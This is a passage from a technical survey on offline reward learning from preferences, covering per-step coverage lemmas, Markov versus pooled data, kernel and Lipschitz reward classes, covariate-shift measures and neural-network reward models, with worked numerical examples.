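Errors at different steps can cancel, since +1 at one step and −1 at another leave the total unchanged, but the target policy might encounter the first error without the second. The lemma rules this out by assuming that the data come from a Markov policy, which chooses each action using only the current state.

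Consider a state s that many trajectories in the data pass through at step 5. A Markov policy ignores how it reached s, so every way of arriving there occurs together with every way of continuing. If some trajectories reach s with an accumulated error of 0 and others with 1, no continuation can cancel both. So if nearly all the total errors are close to zero, nearly all trajectories through s must reach it with about the same accumulated error, b(s), and their remaining steps must contribute about −b(s).

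A step from s to a next state s′ must then have an error of about b(s′) − b(s). When these differences are summed along a trajectory, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving b at the end minus b at the start, both of which are zero. This holds for any trajectory whose steps are common in the data, even if the whole trajectory never appears there. The target policy may also visit states where the accumulated error is not stable, but these states are rare in the data, and the target visits them at most M_step times as often as the data does.

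The published proof shows that if the size of the total error exceeds η/(15H) with probability q on the data, then it exceeds η under the target policy with probability at most 33 · H · M_step · q. One factor of H in H³ comes from adding up the probabilities of an unstable state at each step. The other two come from squaring the 15H in the threshold, which accounts for small errors accumulating over the trajectory. The constant c is therefore 33 × 15² = 7,425.

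The lemma does not imply that the learner recovers the reward of each step. For example, a candidate reward function can be five points too low for every action at step 3 and five points too high for every action at step 4, and every trajectory's total will still be correct. Such errors are harmless because they do not affect the value of any policy.

#### From totals to preferences

To apply the lemma to comparisons, Jia and colleagues join the two trajectories of a pair end to end into one trajectory of 2H steps and reverse the signs of the errors in the second half. The total error of this longer trajectory is the error in the reward gap between the two original trajectories, so the lemma applies directly.

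Their preference theorem assumes that both trajectories come from the same Markov policy, that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that a finite reward class G contains the true reward. If total rewards lie between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1 − δ the maximum-likelihood reward has an average absolute error on the gap between any two policies of at most a constant times

H^(3/2) · R · e^(2R) · sqrt(M · log(|G|/δ)/N),

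where M is the larger of the two policies' per-step ratios. A similar theorem covers direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

A greedy learner needs this bound for its own policy as well as for the target. Jia and colleagues use a pessimistic algorithm to remove the requirement on the learner's own policy when total rewards are observed, and FREEHAND removes it for comparisons. With the data as the reference, the lemma for joined trajectories implies that C² is at most a constant times H³ · M_step, and FREEHAND's guarantee needs no other coverage condition. Its steepness factor is also smaller, since at R = 5, κ is about 150 and R · e^(2R) is about 110,000.

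#### A sharper version

The factor H³ often makes the lemma's bound too large to be useful. In the ten-step task, H³ · M_step is 2,000, which is worse than the trajectory ratio of 1,024 it is meant to improve on. The lemma gives the better bound from 12 steps onwards if its constant of 7,425 is ignored, and from 29 steps onwards if it is included.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, prove a sharper version with a much shorter proof. It bounds the square of the average error instead of the average squared error:

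(E_π g)² ≤ (1 + Σ_h χ²_h) · E_μ[g²].

Here χ²_h is the chi-squared divergence between the target's and the data's state-action distributions at step h. A simpler but looser bound replaces the bracket with H · M_step, which removes a factor of H² from the earlier lemma. Class-relative coverage depends on the average error, so this version is enough for FREEHAND.

The proof turns dependent steps into uncorrelated ones. Let v(s) be the average error still to come after reaching state s, if the data policy continues from there. For each step, define the surprise

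e_h = g_h(s_h, a_h) + v(s_{h+1}) − v(s_h).

The surprise at step h is the change in the expected total error at that step. Under a Markov data policy, each surprise has mean zero given everything before it, so the surprises are uncorrelated and their variances add. The rest of the proof is the same as for independent parts, with surprises in place of the parts' errors.

Comparisons allow a small improvement. The data and the target policy have the same distribution of starting states, so v(s₁) has the same average under both and drops out of the difference E_π g − E_μ g. Using the variance on the right-hand side then removes the 1, which gives

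C² ≤ ½ Σ_h χ²_h.

In the ten-step task this equals 5, which is the exact value. The next table compares the bounds on the ratio of (E_π g)² to E_μ[g²] for the same task. The true maximum of this ratio is 11.

| Bound | Value for ten steps |
|---|---|
| 1 + Σ χ²_h (Yuan and colleagues) | 11 |
| H · M_step (Yuan and colleagues) | 20 |
| Trajectory ratio | 1,024 |
| H³ · M_step, without the constant (Jia and colleagues) | 2,000 |

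### Why the two results are compatible

The lemma does not apply to Zhan and colleagues' example because the data there are not Markov. If it did apply, learning would be possible, since M_step is only 2. The problem has only one state, so a Markov policy's choice of action cannot depend on its previous action. A Markov policy that took each action half the time at each of the last two steps would produce all four pairs of actions equally often. The example's data contain only two of these pairs, because the last action is always the opposite of the one before.

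Adding the previous action to the state makes the data Markov, but M_step is then infinite, so the lemma still does not apply. The target policy for reward A takes the first action at both steps. In the data, the first action at the second-to-last step is always followed by the second action, so the target's final state-action pair never occurs.

Jia and colleagues define policies as Markov and cite Zhan and colleagues' paper, but do not discuss its lower bound. Yuan and colleagues identify the Markov property as key to avoiding trajectory-level ratios, but also do not mention the counterexample.

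Data like these can easily arise in practice when a dataset pools the output of several policies. The two trajectories in the example could come from two Markov policies, one that takes the second action at the second-to-last step and one that takes it at the last. The pooled data are not Markov, because an earlier action reveals which policy is acting and therefore what it will do later. Developers often collect responses from several models, so they cannot assume that per-step coverage of the pooled data is enough.

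Pooling is less of a problem if one of the source policies covers the target by itself. If each side of a comparison comes from that policy with probability one half, independently of the other side, then both sides come from it in a quarter of the pairs. With that policy's output as the reference, pooling increases C² by at most a factor of four.

A few trajectories with the missing combinations make the coefficient finite, but it can remain large. Suppose the last two actions are the same in 1% of the data, split equally between the two actions. For additive rewards, C² falls from infinity to 50. For the class of all functions it is 99.5, so additivity reduces the number of comparisons needed by only about half. If the last two actions were independent, C² would be 1.

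### When each state contains the whole text

The lemma usually doesn't help with language models. The standard formulation treats each token as an action and the text so far as the state. Any way of generating text is then Markov, including a mixture of several models, because the state contains all the earlier text. But the final state and action form the complete response, so M_step is at least as large as the density ratio of the whole response. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the per-step ratio essentially reduces to the trajectory ratio in this setting.

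Requiring the reward to be a sum over steps doesn't restrict it here either, because the last step's reward can be any function of the complete text. If each state in the ten-step task records all the earlier actions, C² rises from 5 to 511.5. The sharper bound is 1,018, because it adds the divergences of all the shorter histories to that of the complete one.

Yuan and colleagues nevertheless developed their lemma to analyse a training method for language models. With four sampled answers per problem, their 7-billion-parameter model solved 30.5% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 28.9% for GRPO, a standard method. The method collected new answers from the current model throughout training, so these results are not evidence about offline coverage.

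The lemma is more useful when different histories lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues give robotics as an example, since a robot's position and speed may matter while the path it took does not. For text, a developer would need a summary of the response so far. The summary must leave out enough for the data and the target policy to reach the same states by different routes, but it must keep everything that influenced how the writers of the data continued and everything that affects the next step's reward.

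## Smooth rewards and kernel classes

One response can be informative about another simply because the two are alike. An answer of 101 words is usually worth about as much as the same answer cut to 100, so comparisons that involve only the shorter version still narrow down the reward of the longer one. To turn this into a reward class, choose a distance d(x, y) between responses and a limit L on how fast rewards can change. A reward function is L-Lipschitz if

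|r(x) − r(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y)

for every two responses. The Hölder condition has L · d(x, y)^β on the right-hand side instead, with β between 0 and 1, which allows sharper changes over short distances.

The usefulness of the assumption depends on the choice of distance. In the earlier question about Australia's capital, replacing "Canberra" with "Sydney" changes one word and lowers the reward by two points. If distance counts changed words, L must be at least 2, and we can then infer little from comparisons about an answer that differs in several words. An encoder that places the two cities far apart would allow a smaller L.

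### A target just outside the data

Suppose each response is a point on a line. The data distribution is uniform on [0, 0.5], the target policy always gives the response at 0.6, and the reward class contains every 1-Lipschitz function. Each comparison pairs two independent draws from the data distribution, which also serves as the reference.

Let the true reward be r*(x) = x. One candidate equals x up to 0.5 and then falls with slope −1. It fits every comparison perfectly but gives the target response a reward of 0.4 instead of 0.6. Its data error is zero and its target error is 0.2, so C is infinite. No candidate that fits the comparisons perfectly can have a target error above 0.2, because the difference between two 1-Lipschitz functions changes by at most 2 per unit of distance and the target is 0.1 from the data. The error modulus ω(ε), the largest target error among candidates with a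 data error of at most ε, therefore tends to 0.2 as ε falls to zero.

For ε above zero, the worst candidate turns downwards slightly early, at 0.5 − a. Its error is then 0.2 + 2a on the target and 2a² on average over the data, so

ω(ε) = 0.2 + 2a − 2a², where ε² = 16a³/3 − 8a⁴.

| Data error ε | Bound ω(ε) | Ratio ω(ε)/ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 4.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 25 |
| 0.001 | 0.21 | 211 |
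| 0 | 0.20 | infinite |

For small ε, ω(ε) is about 0.2 + 1.14 · ε^(2/3). Without any labels, the bound is only 0.7, because the target's average distance from the data is 0.35. C is infinite both for this class and for the class of all functions, but in the class of all functions the target's reward could be anything in the allowed range.

More comparisons between 0 and 0.5 cannot remove the remaining error. The response at 0.6 has a reward 0.1 higher than the best response in the data under r*(x) = x, but 0.1 lower under the candidate that turns downward at 0.5. The labels have the same distribution under both rewards, so every learner loses at least 0.05 on average under one of them, by the argument behind the earlier lower bounds.

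With perfect data, a pessimistic learner picks the response at 0.5 and loses 0.1 if r*(x) = x. It can lose nearly 0.2 when fewer responses are available. For example, if it had to choose between 0.6 and 0.41, it would pick 0.41 and lose 0.19, because the reward at 0.6 could be as low as 0.4.

Stronger smoothness assumptions limit the error outside the data more tightly. If rewards also have second derivatives between −1 and 1, an error that is zero on the data has zero slope at 0.5, where the data end, and is at most 0.01 at 0.6. The weaker Hölder condition with β = 1/2 and L = 1 allows an error of 2√0.1, or about 0.63, at the same point.

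The data error shrinks slowly for such large classes. Zhan and colleagues count candidates with brackets of width 1/N. At that width, the number of places where a Lipschitz function can turn up or down is proportional to N, so log N_G is too, and their bound on the data error does not shrink as N grows. Brackets of width 1/√N, with a larger margin for the confidence set, give a bound of order N^(−1/4). The bound on the excess of ω over 0.2 then falls like N^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many comparisons.

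### An interaction of limited size

The refund example behaves the same way, as the earlier case with an interaction worth at most 0.01 points showed. If c, the coefficient of accurate × polite, can now lie anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, then rewards with c = 0.1 and c = −0.1 can agree on the first three replies and differ by 0.2 on the fourth. On the original data C is again infinite, but in the worst case ω(ε) = 2ε + 0.2, so the unseen interaction contributes at most 0.2.

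A Lipschitz condition alone would be much weaker here. Suppose the distance between two replies is the number of traits on which they differ, L = 1, and the comparisons show that accuracy alone and politeness alone are each worth one point. The fourth reply, which has both traits, is one step from each one-trait reply, so its reward can lie anywhere from 0 to 2. With the limit on c, it must lie between 1.9 and 2.1. The Lipschitz condition requires only that neighbouring replies have similar rewards, while the limit on c also requires the two effects to nearly add up.

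### Rewards with infinitely many features

Kernel classes combine smoothness with the algebra of linear rewards. A kernel k(x, y) scores the similarity of two responses. Under mild conditions it has the form

k(x, y) = Σ_j γ_j φ_j(x) φ_j(y),

where the φ_j are fixed features, usually infinitely many, and the positive eigenvalues γ_j fall towards zero. The class contains the weighted sums

r(x) = Σ_j θ_j √γ_j φ_j(x), with Σ_j θ_j² ≤ B².

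Without the limit B, this set of functions is the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). In common kernels, the later features oscillate faster, and the factor √γ_j shrinks them. A rough reward depends heavily on these features, so it needs large weights, which the limit B rules out. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025) use this class with Bradley-Terry comparisons in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*. They call the assumption very general because common kernels can approximate almost any continuous function on a bounded region.

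The linear calculation needs one change. Let ψ(x) be the vector of scaled features √γ_j φ_j(x), let u be the target's mean of ψ minus the reference's, and let Σ be the average of (ψ(τ0) − ψ(τ1))(ψ(τ0) − ψ(τ1))ᵀ over compared pairs. The difference between two rewards in the class has a weight vector Δ of length at most 2B. If its data error is at most ε, then ΔᵀΣΔ ≤ ε², and for any λ > 0

Δᵀ(Σ + λI)Δ ≤ ε² + 4λB².

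The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

ω(ε) ≤ C_λ · sqrt(ε² + 4λB²), where C_λ = sqrt(uᵀ(Σ + λI)^(−1)u).

C_λ is the regularized coverage coefficient. Setting λ = ε²/(4B²) turns the bound into √2 · C_λ · ε. In the linear section, λ was just a small number that made Σ invertible, but here it marks the point where the limit B becomes more informative than the comparisons.

An eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue s contributes v²/(s + λ) to C_λ², where v is the component of u along it. If s is much larger than λ, this is about v²/s, the ordinary linear contribution. If s is much smaller than λ, it is about v²/λ, which adds about 8B²v² to the square of the bound on ω. That amount does not depend on the data, so the direction is in effect uncovered. As comparisons accumulate, ε and λ fall and more directions become covered, but a direction with s = 0 never does.

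Whether such directions exist depends on the kernel. The kernel min(x, y) on [0, 1] gives rewards with r(0) = 0 and ∫ r′(x)² dx ≤ B². With B = 1 and data on [0, 0.5], an error can be zero up to 0.5 and still reach 2√0.1, or about 0.63, at 0.6. The Gaussian kernel, e^(−(x−y)²), allows only analytic functions, and an analytic function that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere. Perfect data on [0, 0.5] would therefore determine how the reward at 0.6 compares with rewards on that interval, and ω(ε) tends to zero as ε does. C is infinite for both kernels, so it does not distinguish a permanent error from one that eventually disappears. It is infinite for the Gaussian kernel because some errors are arbitrarily small on the data relative to their size at 0.6.

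### Between the linear and unstructured cases

Suppose again that both sides of each comparison come independently from μ, which is also the reference, and that the target policy uses only responses within the data's range. Choose the features φ_j to be uncorrelated under μ, each with mean zero and variance one. Σ is then diagonal with entries 2γ_j, and

C_λ² = ½ Σ_j w_j (E_π φ_j)², where w_j = γ_j/(γ_j + λ/2).

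Each weight w_j lies between 0 and 1. If only d eigenvalues are non-zero, the sum has d terms, and for small λ it gives the linear coefficient. If the features can represent every function on the data, setting all the weights to 1 gives half the full chi-squared divergence, as in the unstructured class. When the eigenvalues decay more slowly, more weights are close to 1 and C_λ is closer to the unstructured value.

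The sum of the weights is the effective dimension, roughly the number of features that the comparisons can measure at the current accuracy. It also equals the average of 2C_λ² over target policies that always give one response, when that response comes at random from the data. Making the data error ten times smaller makes λ a hundred times smaller, with these effects:

| Eigenvalues | Effective dimension at λ/2 = 10⁻⁴ | At λ/2 = 10⁻⁶ |
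|---|---|---|
| Ten equal to 1, the rest zero | 10 | 10 |
| e^(−j) | 8.7 | 13 |
| 1/j⁴ | 11 | 35 |
| 1/j² | 157 | 1,570 |

At the lower accuracy, the first three classes are about equally hard to cover. With eigenvalues of 1/j², the effective dimension grows in proportion to the accuracy, so typical responses are harder to cover at higher accuracy.

### Measures from regression under covariate shift

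Most results on smooth classes concern learners that see numerical scores under covariate shift. The learner trains on inputs from a source distribution P but must predict accurately on a target distribution Q, and the average score for any given input is the same under both distributions.

Pathak, Ma and Wainwright (2022), in *A new similarity measure for covariate shift with applications to nonparametric regression*, measure the mismatch through the probability of balls. Let P(x, h) be the share of the source data within distance h of x. Their similarity measure is

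ρ_h = E_{x∼Q}[1/P(x, h)].

It comes from a simple estimator that predicts the score at x by averaging the scores of all inputs within distance h. For a Hölder function, the squared bias of this average is at most L²h^(2β). Its variance is roughly the noise variance divided by the number of nearby inputs, n·P(x, h). Averaging over the target distribution gives a mean squared error of at most a constant times

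L²h^(2β) + (‖f‖² + σ²) · ρ_h/n,

where ‖f‖ is the largest absolute value of the function and σ² is the noise variance.

In the line example, a ball around 0.6 contains no data until its radius passes 0.1. So ρ_h is infinite up to that radius, 10 at h = 0.15 and 5 at h = 0.2. With enough scores, the best radius and the prediction error both approach 0.1. This limit is half of the earlier 0.2 because the estimate lies in the middle of the range of possible values, while the modulus is the range's full width.

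On an interval, if ρ_h grows no faster than h^(−α) with α ≥ 1, the mean squared error shrinks like n^(−2β/(2β+α)), and no method can improve on this rate for all such pairs of distributions. An older measure, the transfer exponent, is a number γ such that, at every target point, P(x, h) is at least a constant times h^γ times the target's probability of the same ball. One badly covered point can therefore determine its value. Suppose the data have density 3x² on [0, 1] and the target is uniform, so the data are sparse only near zero. The transfer exponent is then 2, which guarantees a rate of n^(−2/5) for Lipschitz functions. But ρ_h grows like h^(−2), which guarantees the faster rate n^(−1/2) for the same functions.

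*A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Zamolodtchikov, 2026) points out that both measures become infinite when inputs are unbounded. It instead uses the transfer function E_Q[p(x)^(−γ)], where p is the density of the source data. Let γ* be the threshold below which this is finite. If the probability of a small ball is roughly proportional to the density at its centre, the mean squared error in d dimensions shrinks roughly like n^(−min(γ*, 2β/(2β+d))). For example, suppose the share of responses longer than x is x^(−3) in the data but x^(−1) under the target policy. Then γ* = 1/4, and halving the error takes 16 times as many samples, compared with about 2.8 times as many on a bounded, evenly covered range.

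These bounds are on squared error, but a pessimistic learner needs only the target's average reward. *Nearest-Neighbour Matching on Unbounded Supports and Covariate Shift Transfer* (2026) studies averages directly and proves that good rates are impossible, even for functions with arbitrarily many bounded derivatives, if the target puts too much probability where the data are sparse. Extra smoothness can compensate for a short gap in the data, as in the line example, but not for this sparsity.

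#### Kernel regression

For kernel classes, Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, assume a density ratio of at most M and analyse ridge regression, which adds λ times the function's squared norm to the average squared error. With high probability, the error on the target is at most

4λM‖f‖² + 80σ²M · (log n/n) · Σ_j μ_j/(μ_j + λM),

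where ‖f‖ is now the norm of the true function and the μ_j are the kernel's eigenvalues under the target distribution. The first term comes from the penalty, which pulls the weights towards zero. The second comes from noise, and the sum in it is again an effective dimension. With D non-zero eigenvalues, the best choice of λ gives an error of order MD/n, and with eigenvalues of 1/j² it gives (M/n)^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. In both cases the shift has the same effect as dividing the sample size by M. Ma and colleagues prove nearly matching lower bounds.

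If the density ratio is unbounded but the chi-squared divergence is finite, the same rates hold with 1 + χ² in place of M. The learner must then know the density ratio and reweight the samples by a capped version of it.

Neither result applies to the target at 0.6, where the density ratio is infinite. The proof for bounded ratios uses the ratio to show that the features vary at least 1/M times as much in the data as under the target. A bound of this kind can also hold when the ratio is infinite, as it does for linear rewards, and C_λ measures this relative variation directly.

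Ma and colleagues also show that, under a shift, a strict norm limit can do worse than a norm penalty. Without a shift, choosing the best-fitting function with norm at most ‖f‖ works as well as using a penalty. With a shift and eigenvalues of 1/j², the error of this constrained fit can be at least a constant times M³/n². When M is about n^(2/3), that error never shrinks, whereas the penalized fit's error falls like n^(−2/9), ignoring logarithms. In simulations of these hard cases, the norms of the penalized fits grew with M, so a strict limit would have excluded them. This problem could affect a greedy learner that relies on one fitted reward, but a confidence set inside the same limit still contains the true reward.

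#### Moduli of transfer

*Help Me Help You* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2024) defines the weak modulus, for any class, as the largest excess error on the target among functions whose excess error on the source is at most ε. Excess error is error above the best achievable in the class. The error modulus ω is the counterpart for comparisons, but it uses average error instead of squared error on the target. The upper pivot is the limit of the weak modulus as ε goes to zero. In the line example it is 0.04, the square of 0.2. The paper's version of the transfer exponent bounds the weak modulus by the upper pivot plus a constant times a power of ε. The expression 0.2 + 1.14 · ε^(2/3) has the same form.

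Many older measures give upper bounds on the weak modulus, and some of these are loose. One loose bound uses the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability must move to turn the source into the target. In the line example, this distance is 0.35. If rewards lie between −0.3 and 0.3, the bound on the squared error is ε + 0.84, although no squared error in this class can exceed 0.36. The Wasserstein distance depends on how far every data point is from the target, but the nearest points matter most for a Lipschitz function.

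Hanneke and Kpotufe also consider adding labels from the target itself. When the class and the loss function are both convex, the rate their moduli guarantee is no better than the rate from the better of the two datasets alone. Lipschitz and kernel classes are convex. If the result carries over to comparisons, those involving the response at 0.6 would help little until there were enough of them to estimate its reward to within about 0.2.

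### From scores to comparisons

The kernel algebra carries over to comparisons exactly. Kayal and colleagues use a "dueling kernel" on pairs,

K((x, x′), (y, y′)) = k(x, y) + k(x′, y′) − k(x, y′) − k(x′, y),

which is the inner product of two feature differences. The reward gap r(x) − r(x′) has the same norm under K as r has under k, so the limit B does not change. One can then treat each pair as a single input and the preference as its label. Feng, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift*, cover a broad family of loss functions that includes likelihood-based classification, which is close to Bradley-Terry fitting. If the second side of the data is also the reference, pairing does not increase the density ratio, because the second response has the same distribution in the data and at the target.

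Ball probabilities are harder to use with comparisons. Suppose half the data are short responses, in [0, 0.2], and half are long ones, in [0.8, 1], but people only compare short with short and long with long. For a target that matches the data, ρ_h is finite at every radius, and with numerical scores a learner could estimate all the rewards. But these comparisons do not determine the reward gap between the two groups, so two 1-Lipschitz rewards can fit every comparison and still disagree by 1.2 points about how much better the long responses are. A measure for comparisons therefore has to depend on which responses people compared with each other, as Σ does.

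Most existing guarantees for kernel preference learning apply to learners that choose their own comparisons. Kayal and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly queries the pair whose outcome is most uncertain and discards responses that are unlikely to be best. It needs about as many comparisons as earlier methods needed numerical scores. Its guarantee avoids the steepness factor κ, which exceeds 22,000 when rewards lie between −5 and 5, because the algorithm gradually restricts itself to pairs with similar rewards, where labels are most informative. An offline learner can't choose its pairs this way. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) covers comparisons of whole trajectories, but it also assumes a learner that collects data as it learns.

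*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) uses a regularized covariance that may still be useful offline. It weights each comparison by the slope of σ at the fitted reward gap, so a pair with equal rewards has a weight of 0.25 and a pair five points apart has a weight of about 0.007. A coverage coefficient built on this matrix would discount only the comparisons with large reward gaps, whereas κ applies the worst case to all of them. The bound ω(ε) ≤ √2 · C_λ · ε holds for offline comparisons, but the lower bounds in this section are for numerical scores, so they do not show whether C_λ gives the best possible rate for preferences.

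In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) study a fixed set of comparisons with Hölder rewards. They fit a neural network by maximum likelihood and choose the response with the highest estimated reward. In d dimensions, the main term of their bound on the loss shrinks like N^(−β/(3(d+2β))), where N is the number of comparisons and β is the smoothness of the reward. With β = 1 and d = 10, the exponent is −1/36, so halving this term would take about 69 billion times as many comparisons. If the best response nearly always wins by a clear margin, the exponent approaches −1/12 and the factor falls towards about 4,100. Luo and colleagues measure the loss on prompts from the same distribution as the labelled ones, so their bound does not cover a change in that distribution.

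## Neural network reward models

Luo and colleagues use a neural network to approximate smooth rewards. Developers more often define the reward class G as every function the network can compute as its weights vary. Zhan and colleagues list neural networks among the general classes that FREEHAND can use. If the weights and inputs are bounded, the rewards are bounded and N_G is finite, so the earlier bound on the shortfall applies under realizability.

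This guarantee is valid but often uninformative, partly because log N_G grows with the number of weights. Luo and colleagues' bound on the sampling error of the log-likelihood also grows with the number of weights, since it contains the square root of (responses per prompt × depth × number of weights)/N. One of their experiments trained a network with four layers of 64 units, or about 13,000 weights, on 16,384 comparisons between two responses. Even if the bound's unspecified constant is 1, the bound for this experiment exceeds the largest possible error.

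Networks of this size can still learn well. Luo and colleagues trained networks with 64 to about 20 million weights on the same number of comparisons, and networks across a broad range of sizes came close to the lowest loss. The test prompts came from the same distribution as the training prompts, so the experiment shows that the error on the data can be small. It does not measure C, which is the bigger problem because if C is infinite, reducing the error on the data cannot make the bound finite.

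### A hidden unit that the data never activate

The most common building block of these networks is the rectified linear unit (ReLU). It computes a weighted sum z of its inputs, then returns max(0, z), so it is inactive when z is negative.

Suppose each response is a point x on a line. The data are uniform on [−1, 1], both sides of each comparison are independent draws from the data, and the data distribution is also the reference. The target policy always gives the response at x = 2. The reward class is

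r(x) = a·x + k·max(0, x − 1),

and the true reward is r*(x) = x. If the class fixes k at zero, it is linear, and C = 2/sqrt(2/3), or about 2.4. The target lies well outside the data, but the comparisons determine the slope, which determines the reward at 2.

Now let k vary. A candidate with a = 1 and k = −K has reward error K·max(0, x − 1). The error is zero on every response in the data and K at the target, so C is infinite. If k must lie between −K and K, the error modulus is

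ω(ε) = 2.4ε + K.

More comparisons reduce the first term but not the second. Limiting the range of rewards can also cap the loss. If all rewards must lie between −3 and 3, no candidate that fits the data perfectly can assign the target a value below −3, so the error is at most 5.

With perfect data, a pessimistic learner rates x = 2 at 2 − K and x = 1 at 1. If K is above 1, it picks x = 1 and loses one point when the true k is 0. A greedy learner that assumes k = 0 picks x = 2. If the true k is −3, that response is worth −1, two points less than x = 1.

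Removing inactive units from the class does not solve the problem. Suppose the unit switches on at 0.9, so it is active for the top 5% of the data. An error in its weight then affects the comparisons, but its effect at the target is about 61 times larger. If the unit switches on at 0.99, the factor is about 1,750. C is therefore at least this large, and it is infinite if the switching point can be arbitrarily close to 1.

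In *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2023) fit a ReLU network to preferences and use it to estimate a policy's value. They analyze learning on the data separately from transfer to the target policy. They assume that the reward is a smooth function of d hidden features, which are themselves smooth functions of the input. With smoothness α and N comparisons, the mean squared error on the data shrinks roughly like N^(−α/(α+d)), and the exponent does not depend on the raw input's dimension. For α = 2 and d = 4, halving the root-mean-square error takes 64 times as many comparisons. For d = 40, it takes about four trillion times as many.

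To convert this error into error under the target policy, Li, Ji and colleagues use a restricted chi-squared divergence whose test functions include every function the network can compute. If the network can compute max(0, x − 1), the divergence is infinite in the example above. A few smooth hidden features can thus make a network easy to train without improving its coverage of the target.

### Gradients in place of features

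For linear rewards, changing the weights by Δ changes a response's reward by ⟨Δ, φ⟩. For a smooth nonlinear reward r_θ, a small change has nearly the same effect, with the gradient ∇r_θ in place of φ. The gradient lists how fast the reward changes with each weight. In an appendix on nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues therefore replace the feature covariance with

Σ = average over the dataset of vvᵀ, where v = ∇r_θ*(first) − ∇r_θ*(second).

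The linear coverage coefficient sqrt(uᵀΣ^(−1)u) then has a direct counterpart, in which u is the target policy's average gradient minus the reference's.

Zhu and colleagues assume that every reward lies between −α₀ and α₀, every gradient has length at most α₁, and every Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights) has norm at most α₂. The weight vector has d entries and length at most B. They prove that, for any λ > 0, the maximum-likelihood weights θ̂ satisfy

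(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ̂ − θ*) ≤ c · [κ²(d + log(1/δ))/N + (λ + κα₂ + α₁α₂B)B²]

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here κ = 2 + e^(2α₀) + e^(−2α₀), the earlier steepness factor for reward gaps of up to 2α₀. The first term shrinks as N grows, and the learner can choose a small λ, but the terms containing α₂ remain.

They remain because a gradient approximates a function only near one point. If the weights move a distance ℓ, the reward predicted from the gradient can be wrong by up to α₂ℓ²/2. Two weight vectors of length B can be 2B apart, so this error can reach 2α₂B² however many comparisons are collected. The error is zero for linear rewards, because they have α₂ = 0.

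Even slight curvature can make the bound loose. If α₀, α₁ and B are all 1, κ is about 9.5. With α₂ = 0.1 and c = 1, the bound levels off at about 1.05. To a first approximation, this allows a root-mean-square error of about one point in reward gaps, although rewards only range from −1 to 1. Lowering this allowed error to 0.1 points requires α₂ below about 0.001. The theorem does not cover ReLU networks, because a ReLU has no second derivative at zero.

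#### Why weights are hard to recover

Zhu and colleagues leave open how to get a bound that vanishes when α₂ > 0. For some classes, no bound on the error in the weights can vanish. For example, if r_θ(x) = θ²x and the true weight is 1, the weight −1 gives the same rewards, so no comparison can rule it out, yet its distance from the true weight is 2. Networks have many such symmetries. Swapping two hidden units together with their connections, for instance, changes the weight vector but not the function. Such errors are harmless, so a useful bound should apply to errors in rewards instead of weights.

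The gradient at the true weights can also miss errors that matter. Suppose the class is a·x + k·max(0, x − b), and the true weights are a = 1, k = 0 and b = 3. The extra unit is inactive on the data and at the target, so the gradient with respect to k and b is zero in both places. The gradient coverage coefficient is about 2.4, as if the class were linear. But setting b = 1 and k = −K gives a reward that fits every comparison and is too low by K at the target. The gradient at the true weights doesn't capture this error because the new weights are too far away.

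#### How far later work has closed the gap

FREEHAND removes the curvature term by working with reward functions instead of weights. Its bound vanishes for any realizable class in which C is finite and log N_G grows slowly enough, no matter how curved the rewards are as functions of the weights. This leaves open when C is finite for networks.

Yin, Wang and Wang (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Differentiable Function Approximation is Provably Efficient*, keep the gradient covariance and prove a vanishing bound for learners that observe rewards. The main term adds up, over the steps of the task, the average length of the optimal policy's gradients after rescaling by the inverse covariance. They avoid the curvature problem by assuming that, for some constant c > 0,

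E_μ[(f_θ₁ − f_θ₂)²] ≥ c · |θ₁ − θ₂|²

for all pairs of weight vectors, along with a similar condition on gradients. Any two different weight vectors must therefore give visibly different predictions on the data. Yin and colleagues point out that the assumption fails when the data do not identify the weights. It fails for the ReLU example and for any network in which swapping hidden units leaves the function unchanged. It does hold for some nonlinear classes, such as an increasing curve applied to a weighted sum of well-covered features.

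Luo and colleagues prove a vanishing bound for deep ReLU networks trained on comparisons, but they assume a fixed, finite set of possible responses, so the theorem covers generalization to new prompts but not to new responses. Each response's reward is its own smooth function of the prompt, and the comparisons must link all the responses. They measure how well the responses are linked by λ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the comparison graph's Laplacian matrix, and their bound on the squared reward error is proportional to 1/λ₂. In the refund example, 1/λ₂ is 2 if all four replies are equally common and about 38 if the right-and-courteous reply makes up 1% of the data. If nobody has compared that reply, λ₂ is zero and the bound is infinite.

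Much recent theory still assumes linear rewards. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) analyses a fixed encoder with a trained weight vector, and Li, Yi and colleagues also assume a linear reward. Latham and Moharrami state that their confidence bound does not automatically apply to reward models whose layers train together or that have more weights than the data can determine. None of these results gives a gradient-based bound that goes to zero for such a network trained on a fixed set of comparisons.

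### The eluder dimension

Other results describe how hard extrapolation can be for an entire class. Many use the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013 for learners that choose their own data. Given a tolerance ε, a response is independent of a list of earlier responses if the class contains two functions that nearly agree on the whole list (the square root of their summed squared differences is at most ε) but differ by more than ε on the new response. The eluder dimension at ε is the length of the longest sequence in which every response is independent of those before it, using the same tolerance, ε or larger, throughout the sequence.

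For rewards that are linear in d features, this dimension grows roughly like d·log(1/ε). For single ReLU units with d-dimensional inputs, *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021), by Li, Kamath, Foster and Srebro, proves that it is at least

(R/(4ε))^(d/2),

where R sets the scale of the functions. For R = 40ε, this is 100,000 in 10 dimensions and 10 billion in 20.

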